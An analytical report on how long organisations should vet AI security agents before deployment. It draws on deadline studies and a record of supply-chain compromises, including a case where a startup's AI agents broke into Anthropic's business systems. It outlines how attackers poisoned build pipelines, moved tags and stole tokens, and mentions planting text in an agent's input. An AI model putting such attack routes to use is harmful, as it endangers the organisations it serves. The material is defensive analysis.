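The 30% cut is the weakest figure in b. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) collected 18 studies that linked security measures to real incidents at organisations, and found that no authority ranks measures by how well they work. A Microsoft study found that login codes sent to a second device reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%, but when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven measures across whole organisations, these codes had the weakest link to fewer insurance claims. The review concludes that results depend more on how an organisation implements a measure than on whether it has one. Reducing the number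 of exposed systems ranked first and fast patching second, which supports doing both while a vendor review runs.

If the agent cuts the risk by only 10%, b falls to $548 a day and even the full 90-day review is worth more than the 5-day check, at about $151,000 against $131,000. Doubt about whether a tool works is therefore a reason to check it for longer. Skipping even the 5-day check becomes worthwhile only when b is about 16 times higher, though vendors often cite the threat as a reason to check less. For this hospital, that means a 4.4% chance of a breach within those five days, compared with 0.27% in any ordinary five days of the example. A hospital that has seen attackers break into its neighbours through a service it also runs might reasonably believe its risk is that high, but a general warning that attacks are getting faster would not be enough.

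The best measurements for c(t) come from software packages, the components that developers download from public registries. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. In William Woodruff's earlier review of ten supply-chain attacks, described in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight had windows of opportunity of under a week.

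Popular open-source projects that delay automatic updates often wait a week. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), 64.3% of the configurations with a general delay used seven days. Probably few projects calculated the seven-day figure. Among adoptions made purely for security reasons, 43 of 75 followed a warning from an automated code checker.

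Other kinds of problem take longer to appear. Of the 112 patches from 1999 to 2001 that Beattie and colleagues could assess, 20 were faulty. Half of those faults were discovered within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days and the slowest took 500. Sabotage by a trusted insider can take longer still. A week's wait would have done little against the backdoor that an attacker planted in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in 2024 after a long campaign to win the maintainer's trust. Santos-Grueiro's figures leave out attackers who control a project's own publishing system, and such attackers published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages.

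All these figures measure waiting while other people check the software, which works for a package with millions of users. An AI security agent with forty customers has far fewer people checking it, and if the vendor runs it on its own servers, there may be no release to hold back. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects to waiting even for packages, because it works by letting somebody else get hacked first. Beattie and colleagues likewise noted in a footnote that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it. The objection is weaker where automated scanners find the malware before anybody installs it. The cooldowns essay proposes giving scanners that time by having the registry hold each new release for everyone for a few days, as the Debian project does for two to ten days.

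c(t) rises steeply at first for crude attacks and slowly for everything else, and the hospital's figures of a third and a half are guesses for a mix of the two. Both figures also depend on reviewers finding as much per day under a deadline as without one, which is doubtful.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats installing the agent as a decision the hospital makes once, but some decisions are easier to reverse than others. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied wild land that someone wants to develop. Developers can build later, but nobody can undo the building, so leaving the land undeveloped has extra value if people may learn more about what it is worth. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty,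 irreversibility and a chance to learn.

A contract can create all three. Suppose the hospital must sign for three years at $240,000 a year, and the agent has a one-in-four chance of preventing nothing. A 90-day trial that reveals this before signing saves an expected $180,000, which the formula does not count. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates this value, the gain from learning for someone who waits, from the net value of waiting, the measure more common in finance. For the hospital, the net value is $180,000 less the $148,000 of protection forgone, or about $32,000. If the contract lets the hospital cancel after 90 days, it can learn the same thing while using the agent, and nearly all of this reason to wait disappears. The other reasons remain for an agent with access to patient records, because cancelling does not recover records that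 have already leaked.

The formula also treats p as a fixed property of the product, but buyers' habits can change it. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) borrows the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. In a market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, sellers know which is which but buyers do not, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers notice that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, if buyers of security tools cannot recognise careful engineering, a vendor that pays for it loses to one that does not, and the average p rises. A high price or a well-known name is only weak evidence of careful engineering.

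There is some evidence that buyers are in this position. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) reports on more than 100 interviews, about half of them with heads of security. Ninety percent of interviewees saw a problem with how well security products work, and one said, "we buy it, and then we cross our fingers". Most organisations had neither the time nor the capacity to evaluate products. A security vendor, Garrison Technology, paid for the author's time. The interviewees endorsed the economic explanation only after the interviewer had put it to them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their accounts of how they buy.

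Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes Anderson's premise, arguing that sellers know as little as buyers, and calls this a market for silver bullets. That seems the better description of AI security agents, whose makers may not know how the agent behaves when an attacker plants text in its input. An informed seller can prove quality by opening its records or offering a warranty. If the seller doesn't know either, the buyer learns little from a questionnaire, so somebody has to test the agent as part of the review.

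Finally, D counts only the buyer's own losses. The same product often runs in many places. Anderson attributes this partly to software markets tending towards a few dominant firms and to managers buying from big names to avoid blame. Take 1,000 hospitals, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $20m failure. If the failures are independent, about 20 hospitals fail in a typical year and the others can take their patients. If all 1,000 run the same agent and one fault disables it everywhere, there is a 2% yearly chance that they all fail on the same day. At $20m per failure, the expected loss is $400m a year in both cases, but when every hospital fails at once, none can take another's patients, and the damage to each would probably exceed $20m. The 2024 outage was a mild version of this. It came from an update, so no review before purchase could have found the fault.

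Hospitals acting separately will check too little, because none of them counts the harm its choice adds to a shared failure. They could gain by dividing the work. If ten hospitals each spent five days on a different part of the agent and together caught half the problems, each would net about $192,000, more than under any of the three plans with D at $20m. But an eleventh hospital could wait for their findings without doing any checking itself.

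## What deadlines do to reviews: natural experiments and buyer surveys

The hospital example assumed that reviewers find as much in a hurried day as in an ordinary one. Researchers in other fields have tested that assumption with natural experiments, comparing decisions officials made just before a deadline with those they made at other times. The evidence mostly suggests that hurry does harm, although each study has trouble separating the effect of hurry from other factors.

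### Spending money before it expires

Most US agencies lose any money they have not committed by 30 September, the end of the federal financial year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017) reports that across 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, agencies committed 8.7% of the money in the last week of the year, 4.9 times the average for other weeks. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that at 9pm every 30 September, colleagues in the east, whose year had just ended, called to ask whether he could use leftover money in his remaining three hours. Consistent with his account, last-day spending in the Pacific time zone rises by 75% on contracts under $100,000, which face lighter oversight, but not on larger ones.

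Liebman and Mahoney measured quality using a public dashboard that scores 686 large IT projects worth $130 billion. Each project's score, from 0 to 10, combines its cost, its punctuality and the opinion of the agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower score. Nearly half of the money spent that week (48.7%) went to projects scoring below 4, compared with 8.6% of the money spent in the rest of the year.

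A few large failures account for much of that gap. About ten last-week projects scored below 4, and together they accounted for almost $8 billion. When every project counts equally, 10.6% of last-week projects scored below 4, compared with 5.7% of the others. The difference in scores is also smaller on that basis, but it remains statistically significant.

The whole effect comes from the CIOs' opinions, since last-week projects did no worse on cost or punctuality. A CIO might mark a project down because they remember the rush, so Liebman and Mahoney compared CIOs who had spent more than three years at their agency with newer ones, and found a similar gap in both groups. They could not rule out that agencies save their least important projects for the end of the year, and such projects might score badly however carefully the agency bought them. There is some direct evidence of haste, because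 contracts put out to competition in the last week were 1.7 percentage points more likely to attract only one bid, on a base of 20%.

The Department of Justice is a useful comparison because it has been able to carry over some unspent money for later IT purchases since 1992. If the deadline causes the rush, we would expect the department to rush its other purchases but not its IT purchases.

| Share of spending in the last week of the year | Non-IT | IT |
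|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Other agencies | 8.5% | 12.1% |

That is what happened, but the evidence that quality also improved is very thin. The department had 15 projects on the dashboard and began only one of them in the last week. That project had the department's highest score, but one project proves little, as Liebman and Mahoney acknowledge. Their simulations are more useful to a buyer who cannot abolish a deadline. They estimate that letting agencies keep unspent money for one extra month would bring 41% of the benefit of full carry-over, and two extra months 66%.

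### Drugs approved just in time

A purchasing officer with expiring money may not check very much at any time of year, but reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) check for a living. Since 1992 they have worked to deadlines that came with a law letting the agency charge drug companies fees. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that approvals bunched up just before those deadlines. As first published, their results showed that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind.

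The confidence interval on the first figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Safety withdrawals are rare, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change the result a lot. Hard cases may also take longer to review. If so, the drugs still under review as the deadline approached were riskier to begin with, and would have had safety problems even after an unhurried review.

FDA staff disputed the finding in a letter to the journal. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) then returned to the question with a richer set of approvals in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and linked the deadlines to safety problems after approval. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged that analysis as well, in *Time Enough for Safety*. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA letter. The critics had an institutional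 interest in the answer, which is a reason to read them carefully but not to dismiss them.

Deadlines that no law created give better support for the general idea. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the most rushed approvals. The pattern holds across many regulators, so errors in the FDA's records cannot explain it. Difficult cases could still collect at the end of a year, but it is harder to see why they would do so before a public holiday.

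Reviewers hurry even when they face no financial penalty for missing a deadline. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter explains that "the FDA is going to get criticized" because investors, analysts and patient groups all start to weigh in once a deadline arrives. A head of security faces similar pressure. If attackers get in during week three of a vendor review, people will ask about the review, but a flaw missed in a hurried check may never come to light.

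Carpenter wants Congress to pay for more reviewers. Cohen and colleagues suggest either spreading approvals evenly over the year or, as the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* summarises it, a "holding tank" in which some drugs approved in busy periods get a second review before final approval. The holding tank closely resembles provisional approval, with the advantage that nobody has to admit in advance that the first review was rushed.

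### Sold first, reviewed later

On 16 March 2020 the FDA postponed its review of Covid-19 antibody tests, which detect past infection, and let makers sell them in the meantime. In effect it accepted attestations, since makers had to validate the tests themselves, notify the agency and state in the test reports that it had not reviewed the product. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws in 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*, 37 commercial manufacturers had notified the agency within two weeks, and 164 had done so by the end of April.

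The FDA had reviewed only 12 of the tests on sale when it changed course in early May. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), an independent review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that some tests performed badly and that others carried false claims of FDA approval. The National Cancer Institute then began evaluating the tests in its own laboratories. By early 2021 the FDA had concluded that two-thirds of the applications for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data.

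The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on COVID-19 antibody tests, mistakenly believing they would diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity (the share of uninfected people whom a test correctly clears) of 97%, but the real figure was close to 20%. Spain received a defective batch of tests, returned it and received another defective batch. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021), which collects these cases, also reports that the FDA's website listed the unreviewed tests and that purchasers mistook the listing for approval. Buyers of security software could make the same mistake with any official catalogue that records suppliers' declarations about themselves.

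The remedy was a small, standard evaluation in which the cancer institute ran each test on 30 samples known to contain antibodies and 80 known not to. A test that gets all 30 positive samples right could still miss up to about 10% of cases (at 95% confidence), so the panel was too small to distinguish good tests from excellent ones. But it was far larger than needed to catch a test as bad as Laredo's, which would have wrongly flagged about 64 of the 80 negative samples. Even ten negative samples would have exposed it. This is the strongest argument in these cases for a short check that the buyer or a neutral laboratory runs.

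On 4 May 2020 the FDA told manufacturers already selling tests to apply for emergency authorization within ten business days or stop distributing them. *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, by Shah and Shuren, two of the agency's leaders, still described every step so far as a careful balancing of risks and benefits. Nine months later Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, who ran its office for diagnostic tests, called the March policy "flawed" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have allowed tests to be sold without review. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) reprints much of their article. They also wanted the government to be able to evaluate tests itself before the next outbreak, so that an independent check could start at once.

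*CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) reports that Shuren and Stenzel did not blame the policy alone. They noted that the White House had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy and that the administration had made insurers cover them free of charge. Some of the flood of tests might have come under any policy. The episode also has no control group, and it is evidence about a lack of checking, which is worse than hurried checking.

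Waiting for a proper review also caused problems that spring. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made the first diagnostic test for current infections, and for weeks many laboratories could not get it to work while no other test was authorized. The FDA responded partly by shortening its paperwork. According to *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a template cut a commercial application from the roughly 2,000 pages of a full approval to between 100 and 200, and the agency had authorized 163 diagnostic tests by the end of July. The FDA also let laboratories start using their own tests and apply afterwards, but it later found design or validation problems in 82 of 125 applications from laboratories. The HHS Office of Inspector General credits the flexible reviews with getting tests out faster and attributes the problems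 to tests that were used before any review.

### How many buyers check at all

The figures on buyers of AI tools are much weaker than the figures on drugs. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. That 64% is made up of 40% of respondents whose organisations repeat the assessment periodically and 24% whose organisations do it once. A one-time assessment is poorly suited to a product that keeps changing, such as an AI security agent.

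The rise looks too large to be chance, but some of it may reflect who answered, because the two surveys reached different groups. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had 321 qualified respondents. The 2026 edition had 804, surveyed between August and October 2025, including academics and people from civil society as well as executives.

The same survey found that 77% of organisations already use AI for cybersecurity. Since 36% have no process for checking AI tools, between 13% and 36% must be using AI for cybersecurity without such a process, assuming the two percentages cover the same respondents. When the World Economic Forum asked what held organisations back from using AI in security, 54% named a lack of knowledge or skills and 39% named uncertainty about risk. Some organisations that have a process may therefore lack the people to carry it out well.

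An organisation could also report having a process if it only asked vendors to fill in a form, or if it had a serious process that managers waived whenever an attack was in the news. The question does not cover how long the checks take, whether they have ever stopped a purchase, or whether anyone felt rushed. The share of buyers who felt rushed would matter most here. The question also does not separate security tools from the chatbots and writing assistants that most organisations buy.

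The Forum does not sell security tools, so its survey is more independent than a vendor's. It is not fully independent, though, because the Forum published the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services, as TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks* (2026) notes. Infosecurity Magazine's *When it Comes to AI Cybersecurity Tools, We're Always Buying Vibes* is a sponsored opinion piece with no data. It argues that buyers cannot fully test most tools before purchase and so rely on customer logos, certifications and the founder's reputation. This matches Debate Security's interviews with buyers, but the piece also recommends platforms that let customers swap tools in and out, so its account of the problem helps make the case for a type of product. Its advice to ask how painful it would be to remove a tool in six months is sensible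 despite the sponsorship.

### From drugs and tests to security agents

A direct test would compare the compromises and outages from security products that organisations bought just before a deadline with those from similar products they bought at other times. Such a study may not exist, and it would be hard to do. Doctors and patients report drug injuries to regulators, but a company whose security agent let an intruder in may never find out, or may prefer to keep quiet.

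Antibody tests are the closest match of the settings above. The emergency was real, the technology and many of the sellers were new, and buyers could not judge the product by looking at it. Year-end IT spending matches less well because the agencies gained nothing by hurrying except the right to keep their money. A hospital that rushes to install an agent during a wave of attacks gets some protection, and the low scores of last-week projects do not reflect such a benefit. The nearest case within government security is the federal review of cloud services, where officials have also granted approvals under pressure.

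Two differences suggest that rushed reviews would do more harm with security agents than with drugs. An approved drug stays the same molecule, while an agent's model, prompts and connectors can all change after the review. Security agents, unlike drugs, also face attackers who choose their targets and would have good reason to prefer a product that thousands of organisations bought in the same rushed month.

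On the other hand, a deadline can take away more careful reading from an FDA review than from many software reviews. FDA reviewers start from a large body of trial data, while many software buyers start from a questionnaire and a demonstration. For those buyers, the greater loss is probably the check they never run, as in Laredo.

None of these studies gives a number for how much less a hurried reviewer finds, the quantity c(t) in the hospital's formula, but a guess is enough to see which decisions are sensitive to it. Suppose hurry halves the share of problems that the hospital's five-day check catches, from a third to a sixth, and the longer review later makes up the difference. The value of the short check followed by full access falls from $125,000 to about $58,000, which is still better than no check. The value of provisional approval falls only from $116,000 to about $114,000, making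 it the best of the three plans.

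## Security products that let attackers in or failed: the case record

In the hospital's model, a product's problems already exist on the day of the review. But in the best-known failures of security and administration software, the product often seemed sound when customers bought it and became harmful through an update months or years later. If most failures follow that pattern, extra days of checking before purchase catch fewer problems than the model assumes, and limits on updates and privileges matter more.

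AI security agents are too new to have their own record of disasters, so the evidence comes from products with similar access, such as network monitors and code scanners, and from LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies' software uses to reach AI models.

### SolarWinds, Kaseya and CrowdStrike

SolarWinds' Orion monitors a company's network and reports faults. It mostly reads data, which would put it near the bottom of the four levels of privilege, but customers often gave it administrator passwords for the machines it monitored. In September 2019, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds. They planted a program on the system that built Orion, and during each build it swapped one source file for a version with a back door. SolarWinds signed the update and began shipping it in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it.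 The attackers then picked their real targets, which included nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the White House.

Customers ran the back door for about eight and a half months before the security company FireEye traced it to Orion in December while investigating a break-in on its own network. SolarWinds could show buyers a security statement on its website and a valid signature on every update, but the signature proved only that the file came from SolarWinds. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued in 2023, alleging that the company's internal assessments contradicted the security statement. A judge dismissed most of the case, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was false.

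Reading documents would not have revealed the back door, but one buyer came close to finding it by running the product. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the Justice Department noticed strange traffic in May 2020 from a server with a trial copy of Orion. The department called in outside investigators, and SolarWinds could find no flaw. The traffic was a sign of the back door, but it was still unexplained when the department bought Orion in August.

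Kaseya's VSA had far more power by design. IT service firms use it to manage their customers' computers from one server, so it can run any command on every machine it manages. On 2 July 2021 the REvil ransomware gang exploited a login flaw in internet-facing VSA servers and used them to send out ransomware disguised as a software update. Kaseya estimated that the attack affected fewer than 60 service firms and, through them, up to 1,500 businesses. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had never bought VSA, but it closed hundreds of shops because a supplier of its tills used it. Victims noticed within hours because ransomware gangs have to reveal an attack to demand a ransom.

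Public accounts of the attack contain little about any certificates Kaseya held, but they do describe an outside check. In early April, three months before the attack, volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure reported seven flaws in VSA to Kaseya. Kaseya had fixed several by July, but not the one REvil used. A skilled tester could therefore have found this flaw before a purchase.

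A faulty update, not an attack, caused CrowdStrike's outage on 19 July 2024. The company's Falcon product watches for attacks from inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can bring down the whole machine. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but CrowdStrike sent detection content to everyone at once. The content file it sent that day made the program look for a 21st field of data when the program supplied only 20, which crashed Windows. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checker had let the file through.

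Microsoft estimated that a faulty CrowdStrike Falcon content file crashed 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Microsoft's certification of the Falcon driver did not cover content files. The field mismatch behind the crashes dated from a version released in February 2024, so a customer who bought Falcon in 2023 could not have found it. That customer could, however, have asked whether it could hold back content updates, which Falcon did not allow at the time. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised staged releases and more customer control.

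### The March 2026 chain from Trivy

Trivy, an open-source scanner that Aqua Security maintains, reads software and reports known flaws. It nominally has the lowest level of privilege, but development teams run it inside build pipelines, the automated systems that test and package software. Those pipelines often hold passwords for cloud accounts and for publishing releases.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the start of the attack to late February, when intruders used a misconfigured pipeline to steal a powerful access token. Trivy's team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the team took a few days to replace the credentials and did not cancel them all at once, so an intruder with one valid token could have used it to copy the new ones.

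On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed older versions of a companion component that runs Trivy automatically. Developers usually request this component by tag, a version label that its owner can move, and the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to their own code. A team that had stayed on the same version for years therefore got the malware without updating anything. The malicious code stole whatever passwords it could find, then the real scan ran and produced its usual output. GitHub, which hosts the code, showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned versions, perhaps because the attackers locked them after tampering.

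CERT-EU cites a headline in *The Register* that put the number of infected cloud environments at about 1,000. Aqua says it contained the attack in about three hours, but Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) lists the poisoned companion component as available for about 12 hours. The attackers still had access on 22 March, when they published two more malicious versions that stayed up for about ten hours.

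CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has confirmed that the European Commission was among the victims of the theft. The Commission received the compromised version of Trivy through its normal update channel. Attackers obtained a key to one of its Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March, and the Commission's security staff got their first alerts five days later. By then the attackers had taken about 92 GB of compressed data from the platform behind the Commission's public websites. The data relate to up to 71 clients of the platform, at least 29 of them other EU bodies, and include names, email addresses and some email content. The extortion group ShinyHunters published the data on 28 March. CERT-EU has high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy, because the dates match, the attackers went after the kind of credentials that the Trivy malware collected, and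 the Commission was running the compromised version at the time.

The same theft gave the attackers a way into Checkmarx, another seller of code-security tools, which traces the break-in to Trivy (Checkmarx, 2026). Its scanner KICS reads the configuration files that define cloud systems. Like Trivy, it changes nothing, and it runs where the passwords are. On 23 March the attackers pushed malicious code into Checkmarx's pipeline components, including one that runs KICS, and into its plugins for code editors. Checkmarx then replaced credentials, but McCarthy (2026), in *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack*, found that the company's login for the software library Docker Hub still worked 30 days later. On 22 April the attackers published a malicious copy of KICS there.

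That copy was available for 28 minutes. According to McCarthy's timeline, the automatic updater Dependabot fetched it for the password manager company Bitwarden in that time, and the malware stole a token for publishing Bitwarden's software. In May, a poisoned Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins, a program that runs build pipelines, was available for 31 hours.

Checkmarx's dates for its own recovery deserve some caution. *KICS GitHub Action Compromised*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that Checkmarx said it had dealt with the poisoned editor plugins by 15:41 UTC on 23 March. Wiz was still asking the marketplace to remove plugins at 22:35. Checkmarx also says that customers who stayed on copies published before the attacks were safe from the poisoned files, and that Mandiant found no intrusion into its hosted product.

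LiteLLM was the next victim, because its build pipeline also ran Trivy. A company puts LiteLLM between its own programs and the AI models they call, so LiteLLM holds the keys to every model account and sees the traffic. It is not a security product, but a security agent may depend on it. According to LiteLLM, every step of its build shared one environment, so the poisoned scanner ran alongside credentials it did not need. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed up for about 40 minutes by LiteLLM's count.

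The short exposure owed a lot to luck. A bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how one user's machine ran out of memory. He traced the fault to LiteLLM and published his findings. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed up for days. LiteLLM held compliance certificates at the time, but neither those nor a review of the February version would have revealed the malicious code, which did not exist until March.

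### LiteLLM's second compromise

After the breach, LiteLLM stopped releases for a week, brought in Mandiant for a forensic review and rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and short-lived credentials, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*. It also added build provenance to the pipeline. A buyer vetting LiteLLM in the summer would have found a recent breach and an unusually good account of its fixes.

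On 21 October the new pipeline ["built, signed and published"](LiteLLM) another malicious version.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the release to a master key that someone at LiteLLM mistakenly put in a public code repository on 27 May. Colleagues spotted the error, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter an experimental system and found a token there with the full rights of the organisation's owner. The attacker then used that token to collect two engineers' tokens.

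A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to ship fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker switch the rule off anyway, so relaxing it may only have made the attack harder to notice.

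The malicious version appeared at 11:40 UTC, and LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00. Removing the last copies took until 14:20, partly because staff had to wake the people with access to one of the registries. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also attributes the attack to stolen GitHub tokens. LiteLLM says customers on its private enterprise release were unaffected.

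Provenance records gave no protection here because the release did come from LiteLLM's pipeline. A check before purchase could not have found the bad version either, and would probably have missed the leaked key, which was no longer in the repository's visible history. It could have found other faults, however. In September, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported that 9.6% of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations on the open internet accepted a default master key or required no login. Shriki's team at Wiz also used an AI coding agent to examine LiteLLM's code and found a way past one of its login checks and a flaw that let a logged-in user take over the host machine. Those two flaws came with the product, and a buyer's testers could have looked for them in the same way.

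### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems. They got in through flaws in other firms' sales and administrative software, a kind of product that needs standing access to staff and customer records. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), relaying *The Washington Post*, reports that the agents took less than 12 hours to get in and reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages.

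Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to IT, sales and human-resources information, and that source code, model weights and users' conversations with Claude were safe. It said that its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral contacted it, that it blocked the access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the findings' importance for national security. Cathedral argued in its report that if weaknesses in common business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations, every American company should treat this as a warning.

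Cathedral, a startup that sells security, benefits from having a famous victim, while Anthropic benefits if the breach looks small. But both companies agree that a breach occurred, which is what matters most to a buyer. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) includes Cathedral's report of paths into sales, HR and IT systems and Anthropic's confirmation of limited access. Anthropic also said it detected "part" of the activity, which implies that it missed some.

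Crónica Viva does not name the software vendors, so we cannot tell what assurance they held. A test could have found the flaws, because Cathedral's agents found them in half a day. But the agents attacked the software as Anthropic had connected it, and a test before purchase would have covered the product without Anthropic's connections. A buyer also usually needs a vendor's permission to attack a service that the vendor hosts.

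### The cases compared

| Case | Privilege | How the failure arrived | Reach | Time to detection | Assurance held | Could a check before purchase have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Reads the network, holds administrator passwords | Update | Up to 18,000 installations, about 110 chosen victims | 8.5 months | Signed updates, public security statement | Unlikely, though one trial showed odd traffic |
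| Kaseya, 2021 | Any command on managed machines | Flaw already in the product | Up to 1,500 businesses | Hours | Unclear | Yes, by expert testers |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Windows kernel | Update | 8.5 million machines | Withdrawn after 78 minutes | Microsoft-certified driver | Not the fault, but yes for the lack of update control |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Reads code beside pipeline passwords | Update and moved tags | About 1,000 cloud environments | About 3 hours | Open code, "Immutable" badge | No |
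| Checkmarx, March to May 2026 | Reads code beside pipeline passwords | Update | Unknown | 28 minutes to 31 hours online | Established security vendor | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Holds keys to AI models | Update | Unknown | About 40 minutes | Compliance certificates | No |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Holds keys to AI models | Update | Unknown | 80 minutes | Signed release, rebuilt pipeline | No, though the March breach was public |
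| Anthropic's suppliers, October 2026 | Access to staff and sales records | Flaw already in the product | One company | Same day | Unknown | Yes, by testing the connected system |

Six of the eight failures arrived through updates. That count slightly overstates the support for the theory, because the Trivy, Checkmarx and March LiteLLM failures came from a single campaign. Counting those three as one failure gives four of six.

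Whether a problem counts as "at purchase" or "by update" also depends on when the customer bought. A company that first installed Orion in the summer of 2020 got the back door on its first day. Several of the updates did damage because of weaknesses that already existed and that a reviewer could have seen, such as CrowdStrike sending content to every customer at once, or the passwords stored alongside Trivy in thousands of pipelines.

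### Would limits have worked better than vetting?

If every customer had refused new files until they were a day old, they would have avoided the bad CrowdStrike file, both malicious LiteLLM releases and the poisoned KICS copy, all of which disappeared within three hours. They would also have avoided the malicious Trivy release, but not the moved tags, which changed old versions in place. To guard against moved tags, a customer has to request the component by its hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, as Aqua now recommends. The Jenkins plugin would have got through after 24 hours, but a two-day wait would have stopped it.

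Aqua says that the version of Trivy in its commercial product deliberately lags behind the open-source version and goes through a security review first, and that the malicious release never reached it. Aqua has a commercial interest in this claim, but the explanation is plausible because the malicious release came down quickly.

A waiting rule has two serious weaknesses. It depends on other people discovering the problem first, which happened in March only because the malware had a bug. SolarWinds' attackers were more careful, and a customer would have had to wait most of a year to avoid them. The rule also delays security fixes. VSA's users needed a patch as fast as Kaseya could write one, and LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can immediately learn from a published fix how to exploit the flaw. Its answer is a private registry that delivers fixes for the most severe flaws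 before their public release. That shortens the exposure, but customers must then trust one more update channel, from a vendor whose pipeline had just failed for the second time in seven months.

Limiting privileges addresses more of the cases, including those where waiting would not have helped. The SolarWinds back door had to contact its operators over the internet. In 2021 CISA told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralised it, but warned that not every customer could run Orion that way. VSA servers that did not face the internet were much harder for REvil to reach. The Commission's stolen key had management rights over other cloud accounts, and CERT-EU now advises giving pipeline credentials only the permissions they need. In October LiteLLM's attacker gained access to the whole organisation because an experimental tool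 was using its owner's personal token.

In the hospital example, if limits on the agent's access halved the damage D, they would save $200,000 a year. That is as much as the 90-day review prevents, and the hospital would not lose any days of protection while waiting. The net saving would be lower because some limits would also weaken the agent's defence. When an agent runs on the vendor's servers, the buyer has no release to hold back, so limiting the agent's privileges is the main option left.

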